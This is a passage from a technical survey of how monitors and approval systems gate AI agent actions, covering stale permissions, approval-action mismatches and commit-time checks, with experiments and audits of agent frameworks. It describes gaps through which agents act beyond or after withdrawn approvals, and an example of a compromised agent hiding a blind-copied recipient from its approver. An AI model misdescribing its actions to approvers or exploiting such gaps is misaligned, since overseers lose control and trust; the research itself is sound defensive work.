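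Both answers describe the past, and an unstable property may have changed by the time the monitor has its answer. To find out whether a property is true now, Cooper and Marzullo require each system to notify the monitor before doing anything that could make the property false, then pause until the monitor releases it. The calculation takes little computation, but the monitoring slows the systems and can change how they behave.

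For urgent cases, Cooper and Marzullo suggest acting before reporting. In a factory with a pressure vessel, they would connect the pressure sensor directly to a safety valve, so that the valve shuts before the monitor receives the dangerous reading. A storage service that blocks deletion of a volume in use works similarly.

### The observation contract for agent monitors

Ferrando's condition for a sufficient view is that histories needing different answers must look different to the monitor. This explains why some of these questions have no answer. When the backups were possibly but not definitely offline together, the same reports fit one history in which the companies broke the rule and another in which they kept it. Ferrando also proves the converse: if the condition holds, some function gives the right answer from the view alone. The proof doesn't show how to build that function for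 a particular rule.

This condition is one half of the "observation and control contract" that Ferrando published in October 2026 along with AgenticRV, a program for connecting monitors to agents. The other half determines when a monitor can prevent a forbidden effect and not only detect it. There are four requirements:

- Every effect passes through a point where the software can hold it back.
- Decisions and effects happen in a single sequence.
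- The software consults the monitor before it releases an effect, and the monitor rejects every forbidden one.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, stops the effect.

The proof goes one effect at a time. At the start, nothing forbidden has happened. A rejected effect changes nothing, and a released one is permitted, so the history never includes a forbidden effect.

AgenticRV therefore distinguishes the points where it can hold an operation from those where it can only observe one. It can hold a tool call before the tool runs, but when an agent at another company reports progress on a task, the work has already happened and the monitor can only respond.

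Ferrando tested how missing information affects a monitor's decisions. The rule required an agent to get approval for an incident before sending a report about it. One system handled the approvals and another sent the reports. Of eight requests to send a report, six were forbidden, either by this rule or by a second monitor's rules on the report's content and destination. The second monitor's view stayed the same throughout.

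| What the approval monitor saw | Forbidden reports sent | Permitted reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems, with incident numbers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Both systems, without incident numbers | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Only the system that sends reports | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Without incident numbers, the monitor could not tell an approval for one incident from an approval for another. When it saw only the reporting system, it had no record of any approval and blocked everything. Ferrando designed these cases for the test, so they show which errors can occur but not how common they are.

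The contract assumes that one central component receives all events and passes them to each monitor in order. Ferrando leaves the question of how to reconstruct a history from several systems to other work. So if an agent's actions affect several companies' systems, the operator needs markers, timestamps or some other way to order the events before the contract applies.

### Logs that are incomplete or disagree

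Vector timestamps put events from several logs in order and can also reveal gaps. Each system keeps a list of counters, one for every system, and adds one to its own counter at each event. It attaches the list to every message it sends, and the recipient compares that list with its own and keeps the larger number for each system. The list on an event shows how many events in every other system could have influenced it. If an entry in system B's log lists 5 for system A and the monitor has only four events from A, one is missing or late.

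This method finds a missing event only if a later one refers to it. If a billing service attaches to a volume and then loses its connection before sending anything else, the monitor's record has no visible gap. When AgenticRV finds a gap in what it has delivered to a monitor, it marks that monitor as out of sync instead of silently continuing with the old state.

An operator may run several monitors to get faster answers or to protect against failures. Babaoğlu and Marzullo explain that these monitors can disagree even if each has a complete and consistent record. Reports reach the monitors with different delays, so one may reconstruct an order of events in which the backups were offline together, while another reconstructs one in which they weren't. The monitors may then take conflicting actions. For a stable property, the disagreement is temporary, because once one monitor detects the property,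 all of them eventually will.

For unstable properties, the monitors can compute "possibly" and "definitely", which don't depend on the order in which reports arrive. They can also use a messaging system that delivers all reports to every monitor in the same order. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee this if messages can take any length of time and machines can fail. Even when the messaging system works, the order the monitors agree on may differ from the order in which the events happened.

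### Copies that lag behind

A monitor often reads a copy of the authoritative state, and how much it learns depends on what the copy guarantees.

| Type of read | What "unused" means for a storage volume |
|---|---|
| Linearizable | The volume was unused at some moment between the monitor's request and the answer |
| Bounded staleness, for example five seconds | The volume was unused at some moment in the last five seconds |
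| Eventually consistent | The volume was unused at some moment in the past |

An eventually consistent copy catches up if changes stop, but there is no limit on how long that can take. The caches in the Kubernetes cluster software work this way. According to the Kubernetes design document *KEP-5647* (2025), an update can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to reach them, and the people running a cluster had no way to see how far behind a cache was.

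Linearizable reads take more work because they involve the central store. Kubernetes has reduced this work with a method from its *KEP-2340*, another design document. The server requests only the current version number from the store, waits until its cache has reached that version and then answers from the cache. The store sends progress notifications, which the cache uses to determine how current it is (Kubernetes, 2024). Before this change, when a machine needed a list of its own programs, the server and the store had to process the list for the whole cluster.

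Several linearizable reads together don't guarantee a snapshot. The monitor that found a total of 150 could have used linearizable reads for both balances, since each balance was current when the monitor read it.

### Testing controllers with outdated views

In 2021, Sun and colleagues traced several Kubernetes bugs to lagging caches and missed updates. *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents Sieve, a tool that looks for such bugs before they cause damage. Sieve tests controllers, programs that repeatedly compare part of a cluster's state with the desired state and correct any difference. Like an AI agent, a controller reads a view of the system's state, decides what to do and acts.

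Sieve first runs a controller on an ordinary task, such as adding and removing copies of a database, and records what it reads and writes. From the recording it generates tests that disturb the controller's view at chosen moments. Some crash the controller between two related changes, so it restarts with the work half done. Others reconnect it to a server with an older state, or hold back an update until a later one has cancelled it. Skipping tests that could not affect the controller's actions removed between 47% and 99.6% of them. Sieve then compares each disturbed run with the undisturbed one, looking at the final state and at how many objects the controller created and deleted.

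The researchers tested ten popular controllers and found 46 new bugs.

| How the bug came to light | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The controller restarted with its work half done | 11 |
| The controller saw an old state | 19 |
| The controller missed a change | 7 |
| The bug appeared during testing without being caused by the disturbance | 9 |

Developers had confirmed 35 of the bugs and fixed 22 by the time the paper appeared. Twelve could cause an application outage and eight could destroy data. Only eight of Sieve's 227 reported test failures were false alarms.

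One of the bugs deleted a live database. Sieve had a MongoDB controller shut down a database and create a new one with the same name. It then reconnected the controller to a server that still showed the old database as marked for deletion. The controller mistook this old record for the new database's and deleted the new database's programs and storage. Checking the database's permanent identifier, not just its name, would have prevented the mistake.

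Error messages and crashes would have revealed only five of the 46 bugs, so a controller with a wrong view usually appears to work normally. The bug count doesn't show how often these failures happen in practice, because Sieve creates the conditions for them on purpose. One bug required a crash within a window of about 0.7 milliseconds during a 440-second task. A crash at a random moment in the task would have about a 1 in 630,000 chance of falling in that window.

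In *Acto*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2023) later looked for other kinds of controller bugs and found 56 more in eleven controllers by checking whether operations left the managed system in the desired state. In a dissertation, Sun (2025), who led the Sieve paper, presents the first Kubernetes controllers with formal proofs of correctness, but still recommends testing, partly because verified programs have to work with unverified ones.

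Kubernetes itself gained some protection in April 2026. Kubernetes (2026) reports that four of its main controllers now compare the version of their cache with the version of their own last change, and wait if the cache is older. The cache could still lack changes made by others. A storage monitor built this way would account for every deletion it had allowed but could miss that the billing service had attached to a volume. The controllers keep the version numbers in memory, and the design document leaves the handling of restarts to future work.

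For disruptive actions, *KEP-5647* also proposes a live read just before the controller acts. If the read shows that the cache is behind, the controller stops until the cache has caught up.

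## How current must a permission be?

When an owner withdraws an approval or a contractor leaves a project, every copy of the old permission is out of date. Stale authorization means acting on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. A monitor could fetch the latest permissions before every decision, but that is slow when the records are spread around the world, and some decisions don't need it.

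### The "new enemy" problem

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the single system in which Google keeps the permissions for Drive, Photos, YouTube and many other services. The system stores more than two trillion access rules and copies them to over 30 locations. An out-of-date copy may still list someone who has just lost access. Google particularly wanted to prevent what the paper calls the "new enemy" problem, in which a removed person can see content added after their removal.

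| Step | A shared folder | A single document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice removes Bob from the folder's access list | Alice removes Bob from the document's access list |
| 2 | Alice asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its list | Alice asks Charlie to add new content to the document |
| 3 | The check on Bob ignores the order of the two changes, and Bob sees the new documents | The check on Bob uses the list from before step 1, and Bob sees the new content |

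Alice may have asked Charlie by phone, in which case Zanzibar's own messages wouldn't show that Bob's removal came first. Zanzibar relies on timestamps from Google's Spanner database to order the changes. If a change *x* could have influenced a later change *y*, Spanner guarantees that *T*ₓ < *T*ᵧ, even if the influence passed outside the system. A snapshot at time *T* contains every change up to *T* and nothing later. Any snapshot that includes Charlie's move therefore includes Bob's removal, which prevents the error in the folder example.

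The document example needs something more, because the document's text is stored outside Zanzibar. A consistent snapshot of the access lists from before the removal would still include Bob. Zanzibar prevents this with a token for each version of the content:

- When Charlie saves the new content, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit. Zanzibar answers from its latest snapshot and returns a token containing that snapshot's timestamp, *T*c.
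- The document service stores the token and the new content together in one atomic write.
- When Bob tries to open this version, the service sends the token with its request. Zanzibar can use any snapshot with *T* ≥ *T*c.

Bob's removal has an earlier timestamp than *T*c, so every snapshot that Zanzibar can use includes it.

### Why the latest state isn't always necessary

Zanzibar would have to synchronise data across continents for every check if it always used the latest state. The token requires only a snapshot at least as recent as the content. If the last edit was an hour ago, any snapshot from the past hour will do, and the nearest data centre almost certainly has one. Pang and colleagues found that checks with tokens more than ten seconds old, which a local copy can usually answer, outnumbered the rest by about 100 to 1. Over a week of measurements, the median response time for these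 checks peaked at about 3 milliseconds.

The drawback is that a removed person can briefly keep reading old content. If Alice removes Bob at noon and the document last changed at 11:00, a check just after noon may use a snapshot from just before noon and still let Bob in. This does little harm, since Bob could have read the same text at 11:30. A service that needs the removal to take effect immediately can send the token from the removal with later checks.

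Deleting is different, because a storage volume's contents may not have changed for months, and a check using the token for that version would accept a permission from months ago. An agent that was allowed to delete the volume last month but didn't has done no damage yet, and deleting it now would destroy the data. Zanzibar already treats edits more strictly than reads by checking them against the latest snapshot. But the check and the edit don't have to be in the same transaction, so Charlie could lose permission between the two and still save the document.

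### Permissions that were never valid together

An action may need several permissions from different issuers. In *Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)*, Lee and Winslett (2006) studied systems that collect credentials over time. A credential is a certified statement of a fact, such as a person's role. As with the bank balances in the previous section, each credential can be valid when the evaluator checks it even if the credentials were never all valid at the same time.

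Lee and Winslett argue that the consistency a decision needs depends only on the security requirements of whoever makes it. They also show that the most intuitive definition of consistency sometimes fails to provide basic safety, and they propose stricter ones. Incremental consistency, one of their four levels, requires only that each credential was valid when the evaluator received it, so a decision can meet this standard while relying on a credential the evaluator has already found to be revoked. Interval consistency, the highest level, requires that all the credentials were valid at the same time for some period before the decision.

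If the evaluator asks the issuer only whether an old credential is still valid, it may refuse an agent whose role has changed from reader to editor, because the "reader" credential no longer exists. Asking for the agent's current role avoids this mistake.

### Weak and strong stale-safety

*Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) considers a group whose members read encrypted documents offline. Each member's machine keeps a copy of the membership record and refreshes it from a central server now and then. If the server removes a member between refreshes, that member's machine has no record of this until the next refresh.

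A simple check on such a machine has the "new enemy" problem. Each document carries the time it was added to the group, so the machine has current facts about the document but old facts about the member. It will let a former member open a document added after they left.

Krishnan and colleagues accept that some staleness is unavoidable and define which uses of old facts are safe. Let *q* be the time of the request, *a* the time of the action and *r* the time of the last refresh before the action.

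- Weak stale-safety requires that the refresh at *r* showed the action to be authorized, and that any other refresh between *q* and *a* did too. The refresh at *r* may have happened before the request.
- Strong stale-safety also requires *q* < *r* < *a*, so the machine must refresh after the request.

Each property has a version with time limits, *a* − *r* ≤ ℓ₁ and *a* − *q* ≤ ℓ₂. The weak property rules out reading documents added since the last refresh, because that refresh can't have shown that reading them was authorized. But unlike the strong property, it lets people work offline.

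Krishnan and colleagues consider both properties suitable for reading but warn that the weak one is risky for changes. A removed member could insert malicious code into a shared program, and other members might run it before anyone could undo the change.

### One removal under different rules

Suppose an agent has worked on a project for months. Project members may read and edit its documents, but the personnel file also requires clearance from the legal department.

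| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | Colleagues make the latest edits to the project plan and the personnel file |
| 9:00 | The monitor refreshes its records, which show that the agent is a member and has no clearance |
| 9:10 | The project lead removes the agent from the project |
| 9:15 | A colleague adds a budget |
| 9:20 | The legal department issues the clearance, and the monitor receives it |
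| 9:30 | The agent makes four requests |

The next table shows what each rule permits if the monitor refreshes its membership record again only when the rule requires it. The result for Zanzibar's rule is for the case where one system holds both the membership and the clearance.

| Rule | Read the plan | Read the budget | Read the personnel file | Edit the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental consistency | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
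| Interval consistency | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Weak stale-safety | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Zanzibar's tokens | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Strong stale-safety | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The agent was never both a member and cleared at the same time, so only incremental consistency allows it to read the personnel file. Interval consistency still allows access to the budget, because it compares the credentials with each other and not with the age of the document. Weak stale-safety and Zanzibar's tokens give different results for the edit, which Zanzibar checks against the latest snapshot. Zanzibar would normally refuse the plan as well, since its snapshots are usually seconds old, but the 8:00 token doesn't require a snapshot that recent.

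If the last refresh could be at most 20 minutes old, weak stale-safety would refuse all four requests. Even under strong stale-safety, all four would have gone through if the lead had removed the agent in the short time between the monitor's 9:30 refresh and the actions taking effect. Only a guard at the commit point would have stopped them.

### Leases and short-lived tokens

A lease is a permission that lapses after a fixed time unless the holder renews it. Access tokens for web services often work this way. The issuer accepts that a withdrawn permission may keep working for up to the token's lifetime, *L*, so that services can accept the token without contacting the issuer each time. A shorter lifetime means more renewals, and work stops sooner if the issuer goes offline.

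Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that for AI agents the number of actions matters as well as the time. An agent that performs *v* operations a second can perform up to *v* × *L* operations after losing its permission, where *L* is the permission's lifetime in seconds. With a one-minute lifetime, a person who clicks once a second could make 60 clicks, and a program that makes 100 requests a second could make 6,000 requests. The desktop agent that Xu timed at 6.5 seconds per action could take only about nine actions. But an agent can also start a script that runs thousands of operations, and a single deletion may do serious damage.

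Parakhin therefore recommends tokens that expire after *n* uses. An agent can then perform at most *n* unauthorized operations before it has to return to the issuer, however fast it works. Krishnan and colleagues used a similar count for offline machines, which may not have a trustworthy clock. With only a count, a slow agent can keep an old permission for a long time, so it makes sense to set a time limit as well. The maximum number of unauthorized operations is then the smaller of *n* and *v* × *L*.

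Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation that measured time in steps called ticks. The table shows the average number of operations that agents performed after losing permission.

| Method | One fast agent | Bank with ten agents | Agents that start misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify holders immediately | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Check with the issuer at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
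| Lease | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Limit on uses | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The fast agent made 100 requests per tick, so a 60-tick lease gave 6,000 requests and a notice that took five ticks to arrive gave 500. Because these figures follow directly from the settings, they confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about real systems.

The limit on uses helped much less in the bank scenario, where each agent acted in about half of the ticks. The timing also favoured the lease there, since only 20 of its 120 ticks remained when the bank withdrew the permission. In the last scenario, the lease was ten times as long as the simulation, so it never expired. No method was best in all three scenarios, so the right choice depends on how fast the agents work and how long notices take.

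Some organisations use continuous access evaluation, in which a service reconsiders a permission before its token expires, for instance when the issuer reports that it has disabled an account. Parakhin cites a proposal from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, to apply the same idea to AI agents. Continuous evaluation can make revocation much faster, but the agent can still act until the service receives the notice.

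Revocation is harder when agents pass permissions on to other agents. Some tokens let the holder create a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know which copies exist. According to Parakhin, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved". Expiry times help only if each copy expires no later than the original. If every agent in a chain of three could issue a new one-hour token just before its own expired, a withdrawn permission could last for almost three hours.

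Withdrawing a permission also doesn't remove what the agent has already learned. As Parakhin notes, an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context.

### A reservation for one action

A storage service can check its own volumes at the commit point, but a different service may hold the approval for a deletion. In that case, the owner can withdraw the approval after the storage service has looked it up. Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation, a kind of lease that permits one specific action once.

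The approval service checks that the approval is in force and issues the reservation, which contains the volume's version, an expiry time and a unique number. In one atomic step, the storage service checks these details, marks the number as used and deletes the volume. If a billing service has since attached to the volume and changed its version, the deletion fails. If the approval changes after the reservation is issued, the storage service can still accept the reservation until it expires.

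Santos-Grueiro proved a limit on this delay, using software that checks proofs. If the reservation has a lifetime of τ and both services' clocks are within ε of a common time, the storage service can use the reservation no later than

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued it. The 2ε comes from the two clocks. The approval service's clock may be ahead by ε, which makes the expiry time ε too late. The storage service's clock may be behind by ε, so it reaches that expiry time another ε late.

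Suppose the lifetime is 30 seconds and each clock is accurate to within 0.05 seconds. A reservation issued at 10:00:00 could be used as late as 10:00:30.1. If the owner withdrew the approval at 10:00:01, the deletion could still go through up to 29.1 seconds later. If the clocks were accurate only to within five seconds, the reservation could be used for up to 40 seconds.

The lifetime can often be much shorter, because the approval service can wait to issue the reservation until the model has finished reasoning and the request is ready. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the whole process took about 50 milliseconds on average, so a lifetime of one second might be enough, although more reservations would expire unused when the services were busy.

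### What immediate revocation requires

Revocation takes effect immediately only if no action that relies on the approval can go through after the owner is told that the approval is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro names two ways to achieve this across services. One is to make reservations revocable, so that the approval service can cancel them at the storage service before it confirms the withdrawal. The other is a coordinated commit, in which the two services agree on whether the withdrawal or the deletion comes first. Both require the services to communicate, so if the connection fails, the withdrawal or the deletion may have to wait.

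A slower option is also available that needs no contact with the storage service. The approval service can stop issuing reservations and wait until τ + 2ε has passed since the last one. It can then correctly report to the owner that no reservation is usable.

If one service holds both the permission and the resource, a guard is enough. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents that fixed bugs in a software library and then published the result. They ran on OpenHands, a framework for coding agents that executes approved actions without rereading the approval. A release service held both the code repository and the permission to publish. After the agent had read the permission, the owner withdrew it for the production version.

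GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each had four runs with each version of the release service. When the service checked only the state of the repository, the agent published to production without permission in all 12 runs. When the service checked the permission in the same transaction as the publication, no agent did so. In 11 of these 12 runs, the agent instead published to a staging version, which its instructions named as a fallback and for which it had separate permission. In the remaining run, it published nothing.

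## Does an approval cover the action that is carried out?

An approval can be current and still not cover what the agent does. Suppose a support agent has permission to close ticket 42 but asks to close ticket 99. Nobody has withdrawn the approval and neither ticket has changed, so fresher data would not help. The monitor has to compare the request with the approval. In a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) failure, by contrast, the approval covered the action when it was given, but a fact it depended on has since changed. For example, someone might rewrite a script after it is approved and before it runs.

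### Seventeen security advisories

Santos-Grueiro looked for both failures in security advisories, the notices in which software vendors describe flaws they have fixed. He found 17 that met criteria he had set before reading them. Each had to name a fixed version, an approval or standing rule, and a lasting effect outside the scope of that approval or rule. The 17 concern the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. He excluded advisories about command-parsing errors, forged approvals and actions that ran without approval, as well as four whose meaning was open to dispute.

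| What went beyond the approval | Advisories | Did something change after the approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The product applied the approval to a different folder or machine | 4 | No |
| It ran a different program or different arguments | 4 | No |
| It ran arguments that the approval display had left out | 2 | No |
| It used different environment settings or a different version of a plugin | 2 | No |
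| A script, a folder link or a setting changed, and the old approval still worked | 4 | Yes |
| The operator tightened the policy, and an action already in the queue still ran | 1 | Yes |

Vendors filed four of the last five, but none of the first 12, under the standard category for TOCTOU flaws. A developer who looked only for race conditions would therefore have missed most of these flaws. The numbers don't show how common either failure is, because OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17.

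Each vendor's fix checks one fact, usually when the action runs. In seven cases, the fix records more of the action in the approval or shows more of it to the approver. The problem is older than AI agents. Until a 2024 fix, Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software, could rerun a script after an administrator had withdrawn approval for it.

### What agent frameworks recheck

Frameworks for building agents often pause a tool call until a person approves it. Santos-Grueiro examined what several of them check when they resume the call.

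| Software | Check when an approved call runs |
|---|---|
| LangChain's approval feature | Matches approvals to waiting calls by their order |
| OpenHands | None; it runs every waiting action once the user confirms |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Looks up the decision for this call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments |
| Claude Code | Checks again where a file path leads when it opens the file, according to its documentation |

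Neither OpenHands nor LangChain rereads the approval policy or the outside state at this point. The other two each protect against one kind of mismatch.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten such frameworks and found similar gaps. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether the call that ran was the one approved. Three passed and one passed in part. In the other four, a program that resumed the paused run or was attached to it could change the call after approval. Five mechanisms also accepted the same approval twice if someone restored the run to an earlier saved state. The audit covers each framework's standard approval feature, and developers can close several of these gaps in their own code.

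### The five parts of a justification

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. At the commit point, an action needs a complete justification, which has up to five parts.

| Part | What must hold at the commit point | Example for closing ticket 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, *g* | An approval is in force and names the whole action | An approval to set ticket 42 to "closed" |
| Premises, *P* | The outside facts that the approval relied on are still true | The ticket is still at version 7 |
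| Dependencies, *D* | Every step that had to finish first has finished | A second agent has completed its review |
| Binding, *b* | The request is exactly the action that the approval covers | Same ticket, same operation, same content |
| Eligibility, *e* | The route by which the request came is still open | Nobody has cancelled this branch of the workflow |

Each type of action has a policy that specifies which parts are needed, but the grant and the binding are always required. Each part comes from the source responsible for that fact, so the approval service confirms the grant and the ticket service confirms the version. The agent can pass along references to these statements, but it can't create or alter the statements.

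Let *c* be the requested action and *J* a justification with these five parts. In the authoritative state *s*, *J* is valid if

Complete(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*D*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*),

where ∧ means "and". The last five conditions test the parts in the table. Complete means that *J* has every part the policy requires, and Trusted that each part comes from an owner the policy accepts for it. Coherent means that all the parts name the same justification. The service may carry out *c* if at least one *J* attached to the request is valid.

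One valid justification is enough, even if others have lapsed. If two managers have each approved a change and one withdraws, the change can go ahead on the other's approval.

### A change that nobody approved

Without the coherence condition, a service can make a change that no approval covers. Suppose an agent wants to close a ticket.

| Step | Event | Ticket version | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
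|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manager reads the ticket and approves closing it | 7 | In force | |
| 2 | The customer adds a comment | 8 | In force | |
| 3 | A second manager reads the comment and also approves | 8 | In force | In force |
| 4 | The second manager withdraws the approval | 8 | In force | Withdrawn |

Approval 3 is still in force, but it was for version 7. Approval 4 was for the current version, but the manager has withdrawn it. A monitor that checks each part separately looks first for an approval in force and finds approval 3. It then looks for a statement that names the ticket's current version and finds the one that came with approval 4. Both statements are genuine and true at that moment, so the monitor allows the agent to close the ticket, even though the only manager who approved closing it after the customer's comment has since decided against it.

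The monitor has confirmed that

for every part, some justification has a valid one,

when it needed to confirm that

some justification has every part valid.

The second statement implies the first, but not vice versa. Fresher data wouldn't help, because nothing the monitor read was out of date. Lee and Winslett's interval consistency, which requires all the facts to be true at the same time, wouldn't help either, because the facts already meet that requirement.

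Coherence prevents this mix-up. The owner of each fact signs a statement of it together with the identifier of the justification that the statement belongs to, so the monitor can detect that the two statements come from different justifications. If the second manager had not withdrawn, the monitor would still reject the combination of the two statements but would accept approval 4's own justification.

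Santos-Grueiro constructed this case, and none of the 17 advisories describes one like it. In a test with LangChain, his software rejected a mixed justification but allowed the change when he removed the coherence check.

### Checking and acting in one step

The monitor in this design, CommitGate, selects the first valid justification attached to a request. This selection is provisional because an approval can lapse immediately afterwards. The ticket service repeats the selection while holding a lock on its records and makes the change in the same transaction. If a withdrawal is recorded there before the transaction, the service refuses the change, and if it is recorded afterwards, the ticket is already closed.

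Repeating the whole selection helps because, if the service rechecked only the justification that CommitGate had picked, it would refuse a change whose first approval had just lapsed even though a second one was still valid. If the approvals belong to a different service, the ticket service can't lock them, so the single-use reservation described in the previous section replaces the grant.

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that every change made this way had a valid justification at the moment it took effect. The proof depends on several assumptions:

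- The policy lists every fact that matters to the authorization.
- Every protected change goes through the service's check, and the check and the change happen in one step.
- The owners of the facts are honest. They never reuse an identifier, and they pair each approval with the version that was current when the approver gave it.

Without the last assumption, the proof would not show that someone approved the current version of the ticket. If the approval service paired approval 3 with version 8, the justification would be coherent and the unauthorized change would pass. The first assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy in practice, because no check can compensate for a fact that the policy's author forgot. The proof also covers only a model of the system, not the Python programs that implement it, and it leaves out crashes and policy changes.

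### Enforcement tests

In one set of tests, an approval service and a ticket service ran separately. The ticket never changed, but the approval could be withdrawn at different moments. The table shows whether the ticket service made the unauthorized change. Each result was the same in all 15 runs.

| Defence | Withdrawn before the first check | Withdrawn just after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
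| The ticket service checks the ticket's version in the same step as the change | Yes | Yes |
| The client rereads the approval and the ticket before sending the request | No | Yes |
| CommitGate with a reservation | No | No |

The version check is a proper guard, but it checks the wrong fact. The client reads the right facts in a separate step from the change. All four defences let properly approved changes through.

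Santos-Grueiro also let five language models choose their own tools in LangChain while approvals and tickets changed. The models attempted 131 changes. The protected service carried out all 62 that had a current approval for exactly that change and refused the other 69. In matched runs, LangChain without the added protection made all 28 changes that had lost their authorization. The models could not prevent this because LangChain runs a call as soon as it resumes, without giving the model another turn.

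An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In one task, every model sent two changes to the same ticket together, both approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. Only LangChain tried to make the second change anyway, and the protected service refused it.

These tests confirm that the services enforce their policies, but they can't reveal a fact missing from a policy, because the program that judged the results could share the same omission. A service that makes all the checks itself is just as safe without CommitGate, which mainly gives several services a common way to select justifications and identify missing evidence.

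CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the first check compared with a simpler program that enforced the same rules, a small part of the roughly 50 milliseconds the whole process takes. Competition for the same ticket is a much bigger problem. When 16 programs tried to change one ticket at once, the first success changed the ticket's version, so the other 15 attempts failed.

### Evaluating again after the approval

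A person may take hours to answer an approval request, and other facts can change in the meantime. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a monitor in which a person's approval doesn't permit anything by itself. The monitor answers each request with permit, defer or deny. If an action needs a person's approval, the monitor defers it. When the person approves, the monitor adds the approval to its record of the state, *S*, and computes the decision again,

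*d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*),

where *A* is the action in a standard form and *P* is the policy. If other agents have used up the budget while the person was deciding, the monitor denies the action despite the approval.

This covers the longest wait, but two gaps remain. First, the monitor decides from *S*, its own record. Fatmi recommends that the evaluation make no outside look-ups, so that the same inputs always give the same answer, but this means a change that hasn't reached *S* has no effect on the decision. Second, the monitor issues a permit with an expiry time, and the tool that carries out the action checks the permit, but this doesn't check the volume or the ticket itself at the commit point.

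The median decision took 2.2 milliseconds. The test results are harder to interpret. Fatmi reports that every deliberate attempt to act without a valid permit failed, but also that coverage in normal operation was 99.93%, where 100% means that nothing ran without a permit. Fatmi attributes the difference to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced.

### Comparing the outcome with the approval

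An approved request can have an effect that nobody approved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. This sets off a trigger, a stored rule that the database runs automatically after certain changes, and the trigger inserts a notification. The database reports success, and a check of the invoice finds nothing wrong. CommitGate would also miss the notification if the service's description of the action left it out.

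Their system, EffectMatch, has the application specify the approved outcome, *A*, in advance. Here *A* contains only the change of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction, keeps the transaction open and collects every change the command has made, including those from triggers, as the actual outcome, *E*. It commits the transaction only if *E* = *A* and it can establish that *E* is complete. Otherwise, it undoes all the changes.

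In EffectMatch, the agent can use an approval only once, for one execution, one version of the plan and the current state of the task. If the company puts the vendor on a blocklist after the approval, the state of the task has changed and the approval no longer works. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the command has any effect, so a program that crashes and restarts can't pay the invoice twice. In PostgreSQL, it also locks the relevant tables from its first reading until the commit, so the facts in them can't change in between.

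Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks and ran each version three times.

| Version of the task | Direct execution | Undo if a tool reports an error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error: correct results saved | 618 of 618 | 597 of 618 | 618 of 618 |
| A change left out: wrong results saved | 354 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |
| A change made twice: wrong results saved | 138 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |

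EffectMatch had an advantage here, because the approved outcomes came from earlier runs without errors. For 15 other test set-ups, the researchers worked out the approved outcome from the request and the business rules, as a real application would have to. EffectMatch rejected all 144 wrong results and kept all 45 correct ones. The comparison is therefore reliable once somebody has specified the right outcome. Specifying it is feasible for paying an invoice but much harder for an open-ended task such as reorganising a code library.

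The other checks are still needed when the outcomes match. In 45 runs, the result was correct but the approval belonged to a different execution. EffectMatch rejected all 45, but accepted them all when the researchers removed the check for which execution an approval belongs to.

EffectMatch can't hold a payment open at an outside company while it compares outcomes. It can restrict the request beforehand and check the result afterwards. If the result is wrong or the response gets lost, it stops the steps that depend on the payment and doesn't retry, but it can't take the money back.

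### Showing the approver the exact action

All these designs assume that the approver understood the request. The approver often relies on the agent's own description, which can be wrong or incomplete. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent blind-copies the email to an outside address and describes the email accurately except for the blind copy.

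The ASU system generates the approval request from the tool call itself. A gateway on a separate machine converts the call into a standard description and shows it on the user's phone, with every recipient in the title and the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. When the user approves, the phone signs a fingerprint of the description. The gateway then runs its own stored copy of the call, so the agent can't substitute another. Janus used the same remedy by copying a program's arguments into protected memory.

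Kodathala and colleagues showed both kinds of request to 15 current language models acting as approvers, a job some agent products already give to models. All 15 approved the email when they had only the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the generated description. Across 23 misleading requests, the generated descriptions raised the models' refusal rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none. In most of these refusals, they cited placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real message bodies. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

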